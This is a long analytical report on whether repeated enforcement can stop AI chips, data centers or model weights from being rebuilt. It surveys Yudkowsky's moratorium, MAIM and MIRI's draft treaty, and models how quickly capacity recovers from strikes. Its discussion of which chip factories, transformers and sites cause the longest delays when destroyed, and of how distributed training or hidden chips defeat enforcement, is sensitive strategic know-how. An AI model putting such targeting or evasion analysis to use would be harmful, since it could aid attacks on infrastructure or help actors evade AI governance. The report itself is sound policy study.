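# Can repeated enforcement keep restricted AI computing power or model weights from being rebuilt?

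## What is being restricted, and how could it be enforced again and again?

Modern AI systems need a lot of computing power, and each finished system is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Governments, researchers and military strategists have proposed stopping dangerous AI by restricting either one. An enforcer might refuse to sell the hardware, confiscate it, bomb it, or keep the file from people who would misuse it. But a determined owner can replace hardware after a raid, and the file can survive in any copy. Anyone who wants to suppress a capability for years would probably have to act more than once, and the outcome depends largely on how fast the other side rebuilds.

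### Chips, data centers and weights

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. Most of it comes from AI chips, processors built or chiefly used for this work, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100. One H100 draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper is a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on extinction risk from AI. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Developers wire thousands of chips together in data centers, large buildings with heavy electrical and cooling equipment. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city.

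To train a model, software feeds it large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called model weights, so that its outputs improve. A large model has hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. Engineers measure the work of training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A training run takes as long as its total number of operations (FLOP) divided by the number of chips and by the speed of each chip. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 sustains about 10¹⁵ operations per second, half its peak rate in a low-precision format. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 16 chips two years, 1,000 chips about twelve days, and 100,000 chips less than three hours. This is why most proposals restrict big clusters and exempt people who own only a few chips.

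Running a model, or inference, means using the finished weights to answer requests. Each answer takes far less compute than the whole training run, and the chips do not need such fast connections to one another. So an actor who loses a giant data center after training may still be able to run the model on a much smaller set of machines if a copy of the weights survives.

Hardware and weights are different kinds of targets. AI chips come out of a supply chain with several chokepoints, stages with few producers and no quick substitute. Nvidia designs the vast majority of the chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three of its plants support the process used for most AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, builds all of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate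 the market for the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. China has an emerging supply chain of its own, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Weights have no supply chain. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and copying it costs almost nothing. The developer of an open-weight model has already let anyone download a copy.

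### Tools of enforcement and ways back

Export controls apply earliest. A government forbids its companies to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to certain buyers. The government can also seize existing chips from a smuggler or a data center. It can legally order a company to halt a training run, close a site or withdraw a model, but the order works only where the government's courts and police can enforce it.

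The other tools can be used in another country without its consent. Cyber sabotage damages hardware or spoils a training run remotely. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010 and was reportedly built by the United States and Israel. Even this successful attack probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit, according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay on one of the proposals described below. Strikes by aircraft, missile or drone can wreck chips and the power and cooling equipment around them.

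Against all this, an actor who has lost a restricted capability (the AI ability itself, or the compute or weights behind it) has several ways of getting it back:

- Repair. Engineers restore a damaged site, or salvage working parts from broken machines. After sabotage of a training run they can return to the last sound saved version.
- Replacement. The owner buys new chips, legally or from smugglers, or makes them at home.
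- Relocation. Surviving chips go to another building or another country, or the owner rents compute abroad through a cloud service.
- Copying. Someone restores the weights from a backup, steals them, or downloads a model that its developer released.
- Training an equivalent. The actor starts again and produces a different model with similar abilities.

Training an equivalent model takes less computation over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better training methods have cut the number of operations needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. Developers can also save computation through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one so that it picks up similar abilities. The actor who trains the equivalent need not be the one who lost the original. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States stopped alone,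 the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would probably need a couple of years.

An enforcement tool usually closes some of these routes and leaves others open. A strike on a data center does not destroy a backup of the weights in another city, and an export ban does not take back chips that have already been delivered.

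### Denial, delay and deterrence

Suppose a country plans a data center with 100,000 AI chips, and a rival wants to stop it. If the rival bombs the site but the country can buy as many chips again and finish a new site two years later, the result is delay. The result is denial if the country never gets the data center because nobody will sell it the chips and it cannot make them. The result is deterrence if the country's leaders expect the bombing and never start building, so no bombing takes place.

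Repetition links delay, denial and deterrence. Repeated delays can add up to something like denial if each strike comes before the target has recovered from the last, which military writers call attrition. Deterrence depends on what the target expects from future rounds of enforcement. MIRI uses the standard distinction between deterrence by denial, in which the target holds back because the attempt would probably fail, and deterrence by punishment, in which it holds back because it would end up worse off even if the attempt succeeded, for example through economic sanctions. A threat to sabotage an AI project is deterrence by denial, and its force depends on whether the sabotage would stop the project or only slow it, which is disputed.

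### Three kinds of target

A rival great power can make some of its own chips, guard its data centers and retaliate, possibly with nuclear weapons. No outside authority can order it to comply. A weaker state may be just as determined, but it has to import or rent its chips and has fewer means of retaliation. A company or private group is subject to some government's law. If that government cooperates, a court order and police action may be enough, without military force. Otherwise, enforcers have to deal with the government itself. Small groups are harder to detect than the others because a few machines running a downloaded model are much less noticeable than a building with its own substation.

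The distinction matters because a method that suits one target can be useless against another. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang base their whole scheme on it. They want to deter superpowers from a bid for dominance, and to keep terrorists and other rogue actors from getting the capability at all.

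### Yudkowsky's moratorium

The best-known call for force came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, in an article that TIME published on March 29, 2023. An open letter had just asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky thought this far too little because he expected that a superhumanly capable AI built under anything like present conditions would kill everyone. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters, track every graphics processor (the type of chip most AI work uses) that is sold, and cap the compute anyone may use for training. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

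In notes he added over the next two days, Yudkowsky said that he meant conventional weapons, but that the allies should be ready to strike even if the target had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He conceded that enforcing an agreement against a country that never signed it would be extraordinary, and cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

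The article doesn't estimate how long a bombed data center would take to rebuild, but its provisions imply some assumptions about this. The compute cap is to move "downward over the coming years" to offset more efficient training, so Yudkowsky assumed that an equivalent model would take less and less compute to train, and that enforcers could lower the cap fast enough. His proposal to track chips depends on enforcers being able to see replacements when someone sells them. According to MIRI, the central premise is that there is a level of progress that outsiders can watch for and interrupt, and that interrupting it forestalls smarter-than-human systems. Enforcement would also have to last, since Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years or more.

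### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if one state seemed about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, rival states would sabotage its project out of self-interest, with or without a treaty. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which comes after an attack, the sabotage would come before the state gained its advantage.

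MAIM's escalation ladder runs from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centers to broader hostilities. The lower rungs give the target a chance to back down. The clearest trigger its proponents name is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and each generation designs the next.

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on export controls, chip tracking and tight security around weights to restrict actors too weak or too reckless to deter. They think governments can control chips because chips are physical goods from a narrow supply chain. Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, so restrictions on weights have to work before the release.

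*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, gives the fullest account of what MAIM assumes about recovery. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that their owners cannot easily move them underground. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips "for months or years". Defending against attacks would take money and time away from research, so even a state that refused to back down would advance more slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja compare the approach with American efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear program. They hope to forestall the most destabilizing projects for some years, until governments can agree on a more stable arrangement with verification, but they do not claim that sabotage would hold a determined state back for good. MAIM can therefore work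 even if states can rebuild, so long as rebuilding is slow and rivals can see it and strike again.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The third proposal, which MIRI's researchers published in November 2025, is meant to prevent dangerous capacity from accumulating, with force as a backup. The United States and China would lead a coalition to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It also bans further training of existing models beyond 10²³ FLOP.

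Most of the enforcement depends on controlling chips. Within 120 days, members would move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (16 H100s, or other chips with the same combined capacity) into declared facilities open to inspectors. Inspection methods would range from cameras to power measurements. Owners could keep their chips and keep running existing models. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members would by default deny exports of chips and chip-making equipment to non-members. Both leading powers would have to approve equipment sales even between members, because chips last only a few years but a chip plant can supply new ones for many more. The coalition could also cap yearly production at a level that allows for replacing aging chips and modest growth but prevents stockpiling.

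Suspected violations first go through a dispute procedure, which gives the accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The coalition's council can then demand extra monitoring, require the government to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of clusters and military attacks on AI hardware. A member may also take them on its own if it has credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence. Except in emergencies, milder measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council must come first. The attacker must publish its purpose and its conditions for stopping, and other members promise not to retaliate. A country may leave the agreement with a year's notice, but during that year it must hand over or disable its large clusters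 and advanced chip-making equipment, and it can still be attacked afterwards.

Scher and colleagues discuss rebuilding more explicitly than the other proposers do. They estimate that if the world scrapped its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to build what it required. They chose to keep the chips for their benefits, and accept that a violator could then move much faster. Some clauses address specific ways of rebuilding. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, and owners may not salvage parts without permission.

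They worry more about algorithmic progress. If the computing power needed to train a given model keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year, and to less than one after three, to stay equally strict. Progress could also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. This is why they would also ban much AI research. The draft does not try to recall weights already in circulation, but it does try to prevent large-scale further training of those models.

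MAIM's defenders estimate that powerful states could cut a rival off from the best chips for "months or years" while the industry carries on elsewhere, whereas the MIRI draft's "decade or more" is the time needed to start again after the industry is gone. Neither estimate comes with a calculation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda that MIRI published six months before the draft agreement, lists as an open question how long a given actor would need to produce AI chips at home, build a data center, or reach a particular level of ability.

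## How quickly can lost AI computing power be replaced?

Estimates of "months or years" and "a decade or more" for replacing lost computing power can both be right, because they describe different losses. The owner of a wrecked data center needs a new building, a supply of electricity and new chips. A country that has lost all access to chips needs chip factories and the machines that go into them, and getting those takes far longer.

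### Buildings and power

The best recent figures on buildings come from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. It estimates that a large operator needs about 22 months to get from project approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany, not counting the search for land and the early permits. Some projects go much faster. OpenAI switched on the first 147 megawatts of its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, after 13 months.

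Many contractors can put up a data hall, so the building is not a chokepoint. An owner who rebuilds after an attack may still have the land, permits and grid connection, and could then finish faster than these times. War slows rebuilding because engineers leave and insurers raise their prices (about nineteen-fold in the Gulf after the fighting with Iran began, by one estimate). Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a long war would add a year to construction in the Emirates.

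Getting power to a site often takes longer than constructing the building. Large transformers, which lower the grid's high voltage to a level a customer can use, are custom-made. North American buyers now wait more than two years for one on average, and sometimes five, compared with one year before the pandemic. Owners in a hurry install gas turbines or engines on the site instead. In the United States, getting on-site power typically takes one to two years, but large turbines (50 megawatts and up) now take two to three years or more, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028. So an attack that wrecked only a site's large transformers could delay the owner longer than one that wrecked only the servers, unless the owner had spare transformers or could take some from another project.

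The effect of an attack also depends on its timing. Chips and other IT equipment make up about 80% of the cost of a data center, and the chips usually arrive at the end of construction. Bombing a half-finished site therefore destroys the part of the project that costs less but takes longer.

### Chips and the machines that make them

Servers full of chips can arrive quickly if someone is willing to sell them. OpenAI received its first Nvidia chips at Abilene in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 of them by December. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. The largest AI data center in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has room for the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s. (This figure is calculated from two Epoch estimates. *Huawei Horinger* (2026)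 estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, and *AI chips* estimates that this is 7% of Colossus 2.) At that rate, Nvidia would make enough chips to fill Colossus 2 in less than three weeks. An owner replacing lost chips would still have to get ahead of other customers, who already want more chips than they can buy.

Most AI chips, including Nvidia's, depend on TSMC and on three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM): SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In late 2025 HBM was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). TSMC then mounts the processor and memory close together on a densely wired base, a step called advanced packaging. If TSMC lost its packaging lines, finished processors and memory would pile up because no other company could join them at anything like the same scale.

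China is trying to make its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), with state money and some foreign parts. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and expects it still to have 11 times as much in 2028. Huawei's supply would be growing fast, but two years of that growth would not come close to replacing the Korean and American suppliers.

Even the most experienced company needs roughly four years to build a leading-edge chip factory and bring it into volume production. TSMC started building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024, and it was able to order the lithography machines it needed from ASML.

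A country that cannot buy from ASML waits much longer. American controls on chip-making equipment for China go back to 2019 (Egan 2025, *Global Compute and National Security*, Center for a New American Security). China has since spent enormous sums on the industry, but Epoch AI still does not expect Chinese-made advanced lithography machines until after 2030. That is a wait of more than eleven years for one of the world's richest states, which fits MIRI's "decade or more" fairly well. In MIRI's scenario, nobody else would have the machines either, so a country starting again could not copy one or smuggle in parts. Unlike the first builders, though, it would know that the machines can work.

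### How much compute there is, and where

In January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents of AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The stock Epoch AI measured had tripled during 2025. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports similar growth since 2022, about 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months. Sales are growing a little more slowly. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after growing roughly 6 times in 2023. Even so, Nvidia alone produces more compute in 2026 than the whole stock at the start of the year.

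This growth would quickly make a list of chips to destroy out of date. When a stock of chips triples in a year, two-thirds of it is less than a year old. If an enforcer listed every chip and then spent twelve months planning to destroy them, the list would cover only a third of the chips by the time the plan was carried out.

Epoch AI estimates from customs records and Chinese production that, since 2022, about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put China's share of the most advanced clusters at 14% in 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, but gives this figure as accurate only to within a factor of ten.

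Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so an enforcer with legal authority over those five companies could reach most of the stock with court orders. The hardware is less concentrated physically. Epoch AI also found that the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but the total has grown just as fast. If the stock passes 38 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 (the 15 million from January plus Nvidia's production), Colossus 2, the largest site, would hold about 3% of it. An attacker would have to destroy more than sixteen sites of that size to eliminate half the stock, and since the other sites are smaller, the actual number would be higher.

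### How fast old chips wear out

If an enforcer stops the supply of new chips but leaves existing ones alone, the stock shrinks as chips fail. In 2024, Meta reported that training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s stopped unexpectedly 419 times over 54 days. Its engineers traced 58.7% of the stops to the chips or their memory. If every one of those faults had permanently disabled a chip, Meta would have been losing about 10% of its chips a year. The true rate of permanent loss was probably lower, because technicians can restart or repair many faulty chips.

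If 10% of chips failed each year, an owner who bought nothing would still have 59% of them after five years. Failures may become more common as chips age, and an owner without spare parts would lose chips faster. Even so, enforcers who count on chips failing would have to wait years.

Companies replace their servers every three to six years, largely because new chips are better value rather than because the old ones have worn out. Leading chips do about 40% more work per unit of energy each year, so a new chip would make better use of the power and floor space an old one takes up. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it. A country under sanctions can keep its old chips running and pay the higher electricity bill.

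### Better methods need fewer chips

While the chips wear out, algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given level of ability. This progress comes from better model designs, better data and better ways of adjusting the weights. Egan uses an estimate that the compute needed halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, close to the factor of three that MIRI uses. The estimate is based on earlier generations of models, and its range is wide, from 5 to 14 months according to *Compute & Hardware*, an online reference page.

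The range of halving times makes a large difference over a few years. Suppose a model needs 100,000 chips to train today. Three years from now, training an equivalent model over the same number of weeks would take about 4,400 chips if the halving time is 8 months. A halving time of 14 months would leave the requirement at about 17,000 chips, which is still a large and visible data center. With a halving time of 5 months, it would be under 700 chips, which would fit in part of an ordinary building.

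An owner who can't get new chips can therefore still become more capable. If the owner loses 10% of its chips each year while the computing power needed for a given task falls by a factor of 2.8, its effective computing power, measured in today's methods, grows about 2.5-fold each year. The owner still falls further behind rivals, who get the same improvements and also buy new chips. Cutting off supply can preserve the rivals' lead, but it is a poor way to hold an actor below a fixed level of ability unless enforcers also slow the research behind those improvements, as the MIRI draft proposes.

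The pace of AI progress may have picked up. In November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic, a leading AI developer. Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the report as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Overall, METR judges that the company now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributes around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

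METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. Researchers often combine hardware and methods in one measure, effective compute, which is how much a developer would have had to scale up the old training run to match the new model with the old methods. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, 2025) gives a careful definition. If effective compute is now growing twice as fast and hardware is growing no faster than before, methods must be improving more than twice as fast. For example, if hardware and methods used to contribute equally, methods would now be improving three times as fast, and the time they take to halve the compute needed for a given result would drop from eight months to less than three.

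That illustration could easily be wrong. Benchmark scores are not the same as effective compute, and METR warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. Outsiders also can't examine much of the case, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on, saying the details "could accelerate other AI developers." Withholding them matters here because a rebuilding actor benefits only from methods it can learn, steal or work out. An actor that has just lost its data centers has also lost the machines that would run AI research assistants, so it may get less of this speed-up than Anthropic does.

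### Spreading a training run over several sites

A developer can train a large model across several buildings, so an enforcer can't rely on looking for one giant building. During training, the chips mostly work on separate pieces of data and then pool their corrections to the weights. Within a building, they do this constantly over very fast cables. Links between buildings are slower, so engineers either pay for fast private fiber or let each site work alone for many steps before it shares compressed results.

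The first method already works for the largest models. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its biggest model of 2023, across several of its own data centers. The second method, training over ordinary internet connections, has produced much smaller models. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines on three continents. By a standard rule of thumb, that run used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, a fiftieth of what DeepSeek-V3 used. Under the MIRI draft, such a run would need approval but not be banned.

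In December 2025, China opened a national network that connects computing centers in 40 cities. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* claims that the network reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. Introl sells data center services, and an efficiency figure is weaker evidence than a large model trained on the network would be. But the Google case shows that a well-funded state could split a frontier training run over several sites, with some extra fiber and engineering. Destroying one site would then slow the run but leave the chips at the other sites working.

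### Who has to do the replacing

A state that can buy chips freely recovers fastest. Egan reports that the 2025 agreement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates allows imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, so replacing a lost site of 100,000 chips would take about ten weeks of the quota. Replacing the building and its power supply would take the Emirates longer. This advantage depends on Washington continuing to permit the sales, so the Emirates would lose it immediately if the United States carried out the attack.

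Making chips at home protects a state from such a cutoff, but no state makes all of its own. The United States designs most AI chips but depends on Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to produce them. A group of allies could replace almost anything, given time. China has companies at most stages of chip production but lacks the best chipmaking machines. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* rates it as 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the chip supply.

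China is also the main example of a state under sanctions. Epoch AI expects Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s and less than 4% of Nvidia's output. If Huawei sent every chip to a site like Horinger, it could refill the site in five weeks. But half of the chips use slower memory that suits only part of the work of running models. Another 430,000 or so depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, and Epoch thinks the stockpile will run out this year. Only about 240,000 will contain Chinese-made HBM. Refilling Horinger with only those chips, each equivalent to about half an H100, would take eight months.

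A stockpile can replace one large loss, but after that the owner depends on what the factories can make. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Open trade would change this immediately. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million Nvidia H200 chips sold to China in a single year would exceed what China could make at home until 2028 or 2029. A poorer state under sanctions, such as Iran or North Korea, has no comparable chip industry, so it would have to smuggle in replacements or rent computing time abroad.

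## How much delay does repeated destruction buy?

A country whose suppliers can refill a data center within weeks loses little from a single raid, but it could lose a lot from a raid every month. The next two subsections use simple arithmetic to show how much it could lose and what the loss depends on. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real country, though some are close to measured rates.

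### One strike

Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every D months, and outside suppliers keep delivering new chips on schedule even if the old ones are destroyed. If an enemy destroys 90% of the stock, the country is back at its old level once deliveries replace the missing 90%. Without the attack, those same deliveries would have raised the stock to 1.9 times its old size, so recovery takes D × log₂(1.9) months, or about 0.93 D. The world's AI compute has been doubling every seven months, and at that pace the country would recover in about six and a half months. If it lost all of its chips, it would recover in seven.

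The enforcer may care more about when the country reaches some larger number of chips. If a dangerous model takes ten times as many chips as the country owns today, the country would have that many in about 23 months without the attack and about 24 with it, because the destroyed chips would have been a small part of the total by then.

A single strike delays recovery much longer if it also reduces the supply of replacements. Suppose the owner buys new chips with the money that existing ones earn, so that a 90% loss also reduces purchases by 90%. The stock then has to double more than three times to recover, which takes 23 months. If the attack leaves the country with nowhere to install new chips, it may have to wait around two years for another site, however fast the chips arrive.

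### Repeated strikes

Now suppose that each month b new chips arrive, a fraction f of the stock fails on its own, and the enforcer destroys or seizes a further fraction h. Monthly losses grow with the size of the stock, but arrivals don't, so the stock drifts toward the size at which the two are equal, which is b/(f + h).

Suppose 10,000 chips arrive each month and 1% of the stock fails each month. That is about 11% a year, roughly the highest rate that Meta's records would support. Without enforcement, the stock would rise slowly toward a million chips. If the enforcer also destroys 10% of the stock each month, it would level off at about 91,000.

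Suppose also that training the restricted model takes N = 200,000 chips. At first the enforcer succeeds, because the country never has that many. But methods improve, and if the number of chips needed halves every s months, it eventually falls to 91,000. This takes s × log₂(N(f + h)/b) months, so with s = 12 the limit holds for about 14 months. The table gives the same calculation for stronger enforcement, fewer deliveries and faster progress in methods. Eight months is a common central estimate of the halving time for AI, and five months is at the fast end of the range.

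| New chips per month | Share destroyed per month | Stock settles at | Limit holds if the need halves every 12 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 91,000 | 14 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 10,000 | 30% | 32,000 | 32 months | 21 months | 13 months |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9,100 | 54 months | 36 months | 22 months |

With a twelve-month halving time, tripling the rate of destruction delays the loss of control by 18 more months, and cutting deliveries to a tenth delays it by 40. In every row, an enforcer who keeps up the same effort every month eventually loses control.

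To keep the limit in place, the enforcer has to destroy a larger share of the stock each year. In this example, destroying 4% a month is enough at the start, but it takes 19% a month after two years and 79% after four. After five years the model needs only 6,250 chips, fewer than arrive in a month, so the enforcer would have to destroy the average chip within about 19 days of its delivery. This problem is why Yudkowsky wanted a falling cap on compute and why MIRI's draft agreement would ban much AI research.

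The limit is less sharp than the formula implies. A country with 91,000 chips could do the same training run as one with 200,000 if it took 2.2 times as long and the attacks didn't stop it first. A country willing to wait might therefore succeed before the 14 months are up. Deliveries may also grow. If the country started with the same 91,000 chips and deliveries doubled every nine months, roughly as worldwide sales of compute have, the limit in the first row would stop holding after about nine months.

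Repeated destruction is less effective if it starts late. Suppose the country already has 500,000 chips when the campaign begins, and the enforcer destroys 10% a month. The stock shrinks, but the number of chips needed also falls, quickly enough that the country never runs short. Against a country with that many chips, the enforcer would have to begin with a very large strike.

### Conditions for attrition

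The arithmetic suggests six conditions under which repeated enforcement can wear a capability down and keep it down.

- Supply passes through a chokepoint that the enforcer can close. Fewer deliveries mean a smaller stock even if the enforcer never finds a single data center.
- Replacement takes longer than the gap between attacks. If a site takes two years to rebuild and the enforcer comes back every year, the site never runs. If it takes ten weeks, the site runs for most of the year.
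- The enforcer can see nearly all of the targets. Suppose that one chip in ten goes to places it never finds. In the example with 10,000 deliveries a month and a twelve-month halving time, those hidden chips alone are enough to train the model after about 34 months, even if the enforcer destroys all the others the day they arrive.
- Attacking again costs less than rebuilding. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, 10,000 chips a month cost the owner about $310 million. The enforcer's side of the bill includes weapons, intelligence work and whatever the target does in revenge.
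- The target has no good substitute. For AI, substitutes include better methods, rented chips and a copy of somebody else's weights.
- The target may give up. An owner who never stops trying will outlast any fixed level of effort, so the enforcer needs the owner to lose interest, run out of money or accept a deal before the time runs out.

A campaign can lack one of these if it is strong enough in another. For example, an enforcer that completely controls the chip supply doesn't need to see every building, at least until the existing chips wear out or methods improve enough that those chips are sufficient.

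Large AI sites are easy to see. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory have built a model in which two rival countries each try to expand their own compute, power, water, data and workforce and to damage the other's. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) reports some of the model's figures. Project Rainier, the Indiana site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, is too large to hide or move. It has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors, draws an estimated 751 megawatts and uses an estimated 458,000 liters of cooling water.

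The same equipment makes relocation harder. Racks of AI chips draw between 30 and 250 kilowatts each, and any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling. Older data centers need rebuilding before they can run such racks, so a country that saved its newest chips from a wrecked site couldn't immediately use them in one. This constraint applies to the newest and densest hardware, not to someone running a downloaded model on a few machines.

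### A simulation of strikes on the United States and China

A simulation published in 2026 uses forecasts of how much computing power the United States and China will own. It assumes that a country could train a superhuman AI researcher or a superintelligence once it has a certain level of effective compute, and calculates how long attacks would delay the country in reaching that level.

The simulation has three main inputs. The first is a forecast of worldwide compute by Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The second is Epoch AI's data on each country's share and how much of it sits in the largest sites. China's share starts at about 14% of the world total and falls to 9% by the date of the attack, on the assumption that the United States will partly close off legal imports, smuggling and remote rental. The third is the AI Futures Project's model of software progress,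 in which developers with more compute also improve their methods faster. Destroying chips therefore also slows research in the simulation, whereas methods improve at a fixed rate in the simple arithmetic above.

The mildest attacks hit either the data centers or the factories. Destroying 50% to 90% of a country's existing compute once has very little effect on the date, because each year's new chips outnumber all earlier ones. This agrees with the single-strike calculation, in which a 90% loss delayed a fast-growing country by less than a month in reaching a tenfold larger stock.

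The longest delay from attacking chip factories is nearly ten times the longest from attacking data centers alone. There are only about ten or fewer advanced chip and packaging plants, and the author thinks that destroying them would probably remove more than 90% of future compute for years, even if ASML and the memory makers survived. But these attacks work best early. By the time a government has clear evidence that a rival's AI is dangerous, the rival has probably installed most of the chips it needs, so destroying the factories achieves little.

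A medium attack combines the two. It stays useful for longer, because a country that has lost its chips depends more on new ones, but its maximum delay isn't much longer.

In the most extreme case, the attacker destroys the factories and 90% of existing compute, then keeps destroying 90% of the new compute that comes online each month, indefinitely. The surviving factories produce few chips, and the attacker destroys most of those. This is much more effective than the other attacks. In the simple stock model, it amounts to cutting deliveries about a hundredfold, which would cause a delay of roughly four and a half years if the need for chips halved every eight months.

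The author estimates an overall delay of one to five years. No version of the simulation gave a delay of more than three years for an attack in the last year before superintelligence. Even that much delay would require hitting several dozen targets in the rival's own territory and along the supply chain. A single target can contain several data halls, factories or grid connections that the attacker has to destroy separately.

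Repeated destruction would be harder for China than for the United States. China would have to destroy more targets, with a military less able to operate far from home. It also depends on Nvidia chips, bought legally or smuggled, so attacking the American supply chain would damage China's own chip supply.

### Pooling what survives

The defender can also make better use of its surviving chips. Normally, many companies share a country's chips and use much of their capacity to answer customers' requests. After an attack, the government could take over the chips and give them to its best developer. In the simulation, the leading company receives 90% of surviving compute and 90% of everything built later, and uses all of it for AI research. This nearly cancels the delay from a medium attack.

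Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the leading company has a quarter of its country's compute and spends 37% of that on customers, the share the author assumes for normal times. That leaves about 16% of the national total for its research. An attack then destroys 90% of the country's compute, and the government gives nine-tenths of what remains to the company's research. Research now has 9% of the old national total, so it has lost less than half of its compute even though the country has lost 90%. If the attack had destroyed only half of the country's compute, the same reallocation would give the company's researchers almost three times as much as they had before the attack.

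A weak attack could therefore speed up the project that the attacker feared most. The author's example is a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which might frighten Washington into giving one American laboratory more compute than it would otherwise have had. But a country that has already given all its compute to one developer has no idle chips left to commandeer after the next strike. The government would also have to switch off services that businesses and the public rely on, and doing without them would get harder the longer the campaign went on.

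### How much the assumptions matter

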